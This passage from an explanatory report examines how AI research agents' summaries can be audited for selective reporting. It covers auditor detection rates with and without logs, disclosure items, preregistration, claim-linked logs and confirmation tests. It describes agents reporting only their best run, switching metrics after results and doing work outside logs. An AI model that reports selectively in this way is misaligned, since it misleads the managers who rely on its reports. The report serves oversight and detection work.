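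Giving negative results equal credit may also help. Citations of negative and positive results became equal after the credit did, but other things could have changed in the laboratories at the same time.

The evidence on review is somewhat better. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, after a reviewer compared the agent's drafts with its plans, the agent restored what it had left out. There was no control group, so asking the agent to reread the draft might have worked too. The agents' journal compared more directly how referees treat hidden and disclosed flaws. Text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If an objection counts equally against both versions, disclosing the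 weakness lowers an author's risk of drawing it only from 69% to 63%, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small.

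## What should a summary disclose, and how can it be checked?

A reader who can open an agent's logs and code should do better than a journal referee who sees only the text. Luo and colleagues measured the difference in the last part of their study of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2.

### What the logs and code add

For each of four problems, the researchers collected 200 projects by the two systems, half with the problem and half without. An AI auditor built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2025, then judged each project. In one version of the test, the auditor received the finished paper, the task description and a list of warning signs. In the other, it also received the logs and code.

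Some problems, such as data leakage and metric misuse, were too rare in the real projects to fill half a sample, so the researchers planted them. To plant a leak, they changed the agent's code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention planting post-hoc selection, which both systems readily do on their own.

| Problem | Paper alone: detected | Paper alone: false alarms | With logs and code: detected | With logs and code: false alarms |
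|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites 53.7% and 81.5%, probably from a later version of the test. For leakage, the auditor with only the paper raised false alarms more often than it found real leaks. The researchers describe changing the code and logs but not the papers, so the papers may have contained no evidence of the changes.

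Post-hoc selection is the problem closest to the omissions in the invented defect project. Access to the logs and code doubled the auditor's detection rate for it, from 32% to 67%, while false alarms hardly changed. This means the auditor found real evidence in them rather than just flagging more cases indiscriminately. But it still missed a third of the cases. The planted errors were also easier to catch because the researchers made sure the logs recorded them. They warn that their method may not catch misuse the logs don't record.

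A newer auditor would probably do better, but it also matters how easy the logs are to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted the same number of errors into research by its own agent, which records where each of its results came from, and by two other systems, then used the same auditing software on all three. The auditors did worse on the other two systems. One had left 50 separate bundles of notebooks and transcripts, and the other a single unstructured folder. Even auditors built on GPT-5.6 Sol missed errors, which the paper attributes to evidence that was available but hard to locate.

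### When few reports are faulty

Half of the projects in the audit test had the problem, so an alarm was more likely to be right than it would be if most reports were sound. Suppose a share f of all reports hide post-hoc selection, and an auditor has a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of a. The share of its alarms that are correct is

d × f ÷ (d × f + a × (1 − f)).

If 100 of 1,000 reports hide post-hoc selection, the auditor with logs and code would flag 67 of them, along with 243 (27%) of the other 900. Only 67 of its 310 alarms (22%) would be correct. With the paper alone, it would flag 32 faulty reports and 225 sound ones, and 12% of its alarms would be correct.

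A report that passes the audit is a little less likely to be faulty than an unaudited one. Before the audit, 10% of reports are faulty. When the audit uses logs and code, 33 of the 690 reports that pass are faulty, or 5%. When it uses the paper alone, 9% of the reports that pass are faulty, so passing is little evidence that a report is sound.

An alarm from such an auditor therefore justifies checking a report but is weak grounds for rejecting it. At half an hour per report, a person would need 155 hours to check all 310 alarms. Alarms are more often correct when selective reporting is more common. If 40% of reports had the problem, as two of the five drafts in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* did, 62% of the alarms would be correct.

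An auditor that has to infer from thousands of log lines whether an agent picked its best run will often be wrong. It's much easier to check an agent's disclosure that it reported the best of 12 runs.

### What an adequate summary contains

A summary of an agent's experiments should include six items. Most of them take only a few words, and software can produce much of each from the log.

| Item | What the reader can do with it | What software can take from the log |
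|---|---|---|
| Runs launched, finished and reported | Estimate how much luck could have contributed | All three counts, and the error message of each crashed run |
| Branches dropped, and why | Judge how fragile the successful approach is, and avoid repeating the others | Which versions the agent stopped building on, and how many runs each had |
| Metric as planned and as used | Ask for the planned metric if it changed | Both metrics, and how many results existed when it changed |
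| Rule for choosing the headline result | Tell a typical result from the best one | Where the reported run ranks among all runs on each metric |
| Spread across seeds | Compare the gain with the noise | The number of repeats, their average and their range |
| A link from each number to its run | Check any number without searching the log | The file that contains the number, and the run that wrote it |

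The software can do this only if the log has the right entries. For example, it needs a dated plan to compare the planned metric with the actual one. The last item is the hardest to automate, because the number checker described earlier found only about a third of the correct numbers. An agent could make this check easier by writing the run's identifier next to each number.

A log can show that an agent stopped work on a branch after eight runs, but usually not why, so the agent has to supply the reasons. It should write them down when it makes each decision, because they are what it is most likely to lose when software compacts its working text. In *K-Dense BYOK*, by Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), a research assistant records its reasons in a notebook as it works. It can correct an entry only by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it.

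The application also logs every action the same assistant takes, recording the tool, the inputs, the time and the files read and written. It stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the file does. The assistant has no tool for writing to this log, because a record it could write would be weak evidence of what it did.

The log also labels the evidence for each link between an action and a file. A link is "observed" if the application detected it directly or found it by comparing the folder before and after a command. It is "inferred" if another action could have caused the change, and "declared" if the only evidence is the agent's own report. A summary could use the same labels to show readers which facts are based only on the agent's report.

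The application's monitoring is incomplete because it doesn't track subagents as they work and has to reconstruct their actions from the subagents' own records. Brueckner and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the assistant, found that it did better than two commercial rivals in a comparison on 20 research tasks. The comparison scored the files that each system delivered and didn't test the log.

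To check whether an agent reported everything, an auditor should start with the results rather than the report. *RIDAR* (2026) describes an auditor that first lists the goal, the constraints and every observed result, including those from unsuccessful and incomplete runs. It then checks the agent's plans, experiments and claims against that list. A script that regenerates the reported numbers, like the one the agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had to supply, needs no AI and is a good check on those numbers. But it would not have caught the selective reporting in either of the two drafts where it occurred, because the numbers in both were correct.

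### The defect summary, rewritten

The agent in the invented project wrote only that the new method beats the baseline by 1.9 points. With some further invented details, an adequate summary might read:

> The new method isn't ready to replace the existing one. Its best run (run 17) leads by 1.9 points on F1, but by only 0.1 on accuracy, the planned metric. The main metric was changed to F1 after 14 runs had finished; the reason given is that defects are rare. Run 17 had the highest F1 of the 12 finished runs of this approach, whose F1 leads over the existing method ranged from −1.3 to 1.9 points and averaged 0.3. It has been run with only one seed. A second approach ended after 8 runs, none of which beat the existing method on accuracy. Of the 26 runs launched, 6 didn't finish: 4 filled the disk and 2 failed on dark photographs. A suggested next step is to run both run 17's version and the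 existing method ten more times each, on unused photographs.

This is about 120 words, and each number would link to its run. Software could fill in almost all of the numbers, but the agent would have to explain the change in metric and notice that the photographs in the last two failed runs were dark.

The manager can now estimate how much of the best version's lead could be luck, which the original summary made impossible. If the 12 versions are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best should score about 1.63 points above their average. The average lead is 0.3 points, so the best version should lead by about 1.9 even if it is no better than the others. That doesn't prove the new method is useless, but it explains why the agent suggests more runs. Ten runs of each method would measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.45 points (√(2/10)),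 so a true lead of 1.9 would be easy to see.

The conclusion comes first because many readers will stop there, and long disclosures can bury it, as they did in the shadow evaluations.

### Committing to a plan

With a preregistered plan, the manager would have known from the start that accuracy was the deciding metric. Preregistration normally works because the researcher writes the plan before the data exist. An agent often has the data from the beginning and can run an analysis in minutes, so a dated plan shows only that it came before the logged runs. Someone also has to compare the plan with the report, as researchers did for the Danish trials.

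*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template for studies in which AI agents are the participants. Researchers would fix the exact model, its settings and the wording of every prompt, disclose any pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from exploratory ones. The template covers the choices that researchers can most easily adjust, but they could still test them all privately before registering.

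Thomas and colleagues propose a clever safeguard for research that uses a language model to label data. Researchers can try out prompts and settings on current models for as long as they like. They then register the whole procedure, along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model that comes out. Because that model didn't exist when they registered the procedure, they couldn't have tuned their prompts on it.

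The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the right answer was presumably none. In the other, models read two consecutive days of a person's food diary and judged on which day the person ate less. The answer should be the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models and counted a combination as a successful hack if it put the result at least 3 percentage points above the truth. Successful hacks failed on the next model released in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

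They also preregistered their own study. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the latest model failed on the next one, Grok 4.20. When they built real effects into the diary data, the procedure detected them about as often as a repeat on the same model would have. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

In the diary task, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration crossed the 3-point threshold. A configuration picked at random would therefore have failed on the next model about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the successful hacks did (73%). Tuning a prompt on today's model apparently gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next one, as the method requires. But the researcher still has roughly a one in four chance of getting a false result in one attempt, because 3 points is a small difference to measure with 100 items. A stricter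 threshold would lower that chance.

Someone could also register several procedures privately and publish only the one that worked. With five independent procedures, each with a 27% chance of carrying over, there is a 79% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.73^5). Thomas and colleagues note that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another makes plans public after an embargo. Waiting for a better model wouldn't be enough, since four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations.

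The method applies only where a language model produces the data. The equivalent for the defect detector would be photographs the factory hasn't taken yet.

Preregistration can set back researchers who take it seriously. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes an AI-assisted study of funding guidelines. The study's preregistered plan included a condition for stopping. The team ran the planned test on years of documents that nobody on the project had read, and the result met that condition. The team withdrew its main claim and went back to revise the plan and register again.

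### Mapping the choices

A plan lists the choices a researcher expects to make, while *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) recovers the choices from finished code. It uses language models to split each analysis script into decisions, such as how to handle missing values, and to link each decision to the sentence in the report that mentions it, if there is one. It then groups decisions from many analyses of the same question into forks, which are choices between alternatives. It keeps two options in separate forks if a language model judges that one competent analyst could sensibly do both in the same script.

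The researchers applied this to the question about football referees and red cards, using 204 analyses by agents from the study by Bertran and colleagues and 19 by human teams. They found 317 forks. Of these, 17 were "pivotal", which means that at least a quarter of the analyses reached the fork and that they were really divided over it. The measure of division is the effective number of options,

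1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is the share of analyses that took one option. A 90–10 split gives 1.2 effective options and a 60–40 split gives 1.9. A pivotal fork needs more than 1.5.

The most useful output for disclosure is the list of decisions that appear in the code but not in the report, which made up 7% to 9% of all decisions. In a separate check, the researchers tried to recover the decisions from the reports alone and found about 64% of them for agents and 53% for human teams. An agent could compare its own draft with its code before sending it and add any missing decisions.

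The map also included choices missing from the fixed set of categories that Bertran and colleagues had used to sort their agents' decisions. Of the decision points that analyses reached most often in the new map, 60% had no counterpart in that set. A map like this could help people decide which analyses belong in the reference set for an m-value.

The method cost $804 in model calls, or about $3.60 per analysis. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one build of the map appeared again in a second build. The rare forks were not stable, and the total number of forks varied from 281 to 317 on identical input. The share of undisclosed decisions is also uncertain, because in one comparison it roughly doubled when a different Claude model did the reading, and the researchers don't yet know which model was right.

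ForkSCOPE needs many analyses of one question to build a map, and it uses only the final scripts. If an agent tried 100 models, deleted 99 and submitted a script with the remaining one, the map would show only one set of choices from that agent. The manager could learn from the map that F1 was a choice and that other analysts preferred accuracy, but not that this agent already had 14 results when it chose F1.

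### Linking claims to events

A record of events as they happen would show that. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for one. Ordinary logs of AI agents list every model call and command, but finding the evidence for one sentence in a paper can require reading thousands of entries. In the proposed format, every claim in a report gets its own entry, with a link to the file it is based on and the value the agent took from that file. A checker then adds an entry recording whether the two agree.

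In one of their examples, a draft gives a score of 87.4. The claim's entry points to the results of run 7, where the checker finds 84.7 and records a failure. A reader could ask for all failed claims and find this one. New entries never overwrite old ones, so the error stays on record even if the agent corrects the number.

The format also has entries for what the agent selected and rejected, and these matter more for omissions. In the defect project, the claim of a 1.9-point lead would pass the check because run 17 did have that lead. But the entry recording the choice of run 17 as the headline result would show that it was chosen over 11 other finished runs on the branch. If a company has to hide part of the record, it can remove an entry's contents but leave a mark that the entry existed.

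Yin and colleagues haven't tested whether this format helps anyone. They say it is worthwhile only if it reduces the work of reviewing and doesn't become "another artifact reviewers ignore". They suggest full links for the important claims and only a simple identifier for everything else, because the format also adds work for the agent's developers. A metric could still be badly chosen even if the record describing it is complete and accurate.

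In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a similar system, XCIENTIST, which links each claim it makes to its sources, code and experiments. They audited it themselves on three research topics and found that between 3.6% and 16.7% of its claims had an unresolved mismatch with one of these. Three other systems had higher rates in every comparison. This is good evidence that XCIENTIST is more faithful, but a mismatch is a false or unsupported statement, so the audit provides little information about omissions.

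The package that accompanies *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) contains 16 claims, 94 steps of exploration and records of 36 work sessions. One session record includes a test in which the proposed format scored 88.2% and the ordinary baseline scored 93.2%, the first paper on which the baseline had won. The record also lists the claim that this result affects. An AI writing a summary from such a record would at least have access to the unfavorable result.

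### Testing the winner again

All of these records help a reader judge how much luck contributed to a result, and rerunning the winner on fresh data measures that luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an unusually clear example. (This is Nguyen Minh Thang, not the Viet Nguyen who reviewed the agents' detector paper.) The project was an entry in a competition for agents that fix bugs in Python software. AI agents built the tools, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while a human owner approved the machine time and releases.

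Three attempts to improve an agent based on a small open model each began with a screen, in which several variants and the unchanged agent tried the same 48 tasks twice. The variant that solved the most tasks went on to a confirmation test on new tasks. To pass, it had to gain at least 3.45 percentage points with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 and meet some further conditions, all fixed in advance.

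| What changed | Variants screened | Lead of the best variant in the screen | Chance of such a lead if no variant differed | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | 6.2 points | 9% | −0.35 points |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | 1.0 point | 59% | −0.39 points |
| An added sub-agent | 2 | 5.2 points | 10% | 4.10 points |

Without the confirmation tests, a summary could have accurately reported that a new prompt raised the share of tasks the agent solved by 6.2 points in a screen of five variants. All five beat the unchanged agent, which makes the result seem more convincing, but they shared one baseline score, the lowest of the three that the unchanged agent got on those tasks.

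The size of the leads fits the formula for the best of several runs. A variant's score in the screen varied by about 2.1 points from luck alone, so the best of five equal variants should lead by about 2.4 points (1.16 × 2.1), and the best of two by about 1.2.

The third variant kept most of its lead and gained more than the rule required, but it failed because its p-value was 0.04. It may well be a real improvement. Before the test, Nguyen had estimated that a test of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. A strict rule protects readers from lucky results, but it also rejects many real improvements unless the test is large.

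Each confirmation took little compute, up to about a thousand runs and three hours on one workstation. Fresh tasks were scarcer, because the project's experiments had used 479 of the 579 usable tasks. Most of the remaining 100 came from a single piece of software, so they couldn't show that a gain was general. The second and third confirmations had already shared 128 tasks, and the agents had built the third variant after seeing the second result. The factory would face the same problem with its photographs, because each comparison on the unused ones makes them a little less fresh.

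People also have to stick to the rule after they see the results. In simulations with no real effect, a candidate passed less than 2% of the time. When the simulated researcher could drop the worst tasks after seeing the outcomes, the rate rose to 32% or 41%, depending on the set of tasks.

### Publishing everything

Nguyen also released one row of data for each of the 9,660 recorded agent runs, most of which came from experiments that found no difference. Each row gives the task, the variant, the outcome, how the run ended, and how much time and text it used. Scripts recalculate the results from these rows. Anyone who suspects that the reported comparison was the best of many can count the other comparisons in the data.

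This makes some kinds of selective reporting very difficult, and storing the rows costs almost nothing. But the rows don't include the agents' prompts, because the competition was still running, so other people can't rebuild the variants. Companies would often have similar reasons to withhold information.

Even this record is incomplete. The results of one experiment, in which a larger model solved 18 of 30 tasks, and of one test run on the workstation could not be retrieved. Readers would know this only because the paper lists both. In another experiment, nobody had recorded how the tasks were chosen.

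Very few people will read 9,660 rows, so the record can't replace a good summary. Nguyen's abstract states that three changes led their screens and that none was confirmed, which tells most readers what they need, and the few who want to check can read the rows. Pairing a summary with a full record seems sensible for agents in general, although I know of no experiment among these proposals that has measured whether it helps managers make better decisions.

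### Runs that nobody logged

These checks all depend on what the agent or its software recorded. No field in a record "reveals an event that was never written" (*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026). Incomplete records are common, as the submissions in *Into the Unknown* showed.

Software that logs actions from outside the agent solves much of the problem, but it doesn't record work done elsewhere. An agent might start a job on a rented machine, or a user might run three agents and keep the log of only one. Preregistration doesn't help either if the agent tried the analysis before registering the plan.

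An independent measure of the work can reveal some of the gaps. If the agent in the defect project rented its processors, the company can compare the bill with the log. Suppose the 26 logged runs account for 52 hours and the bill is for 80. The other 28 hours could be idle time, data preparation, or another 14 runs. The manager can't tell which from the bill, but can ask about those hours before accepting that run 17 was the best of 12.
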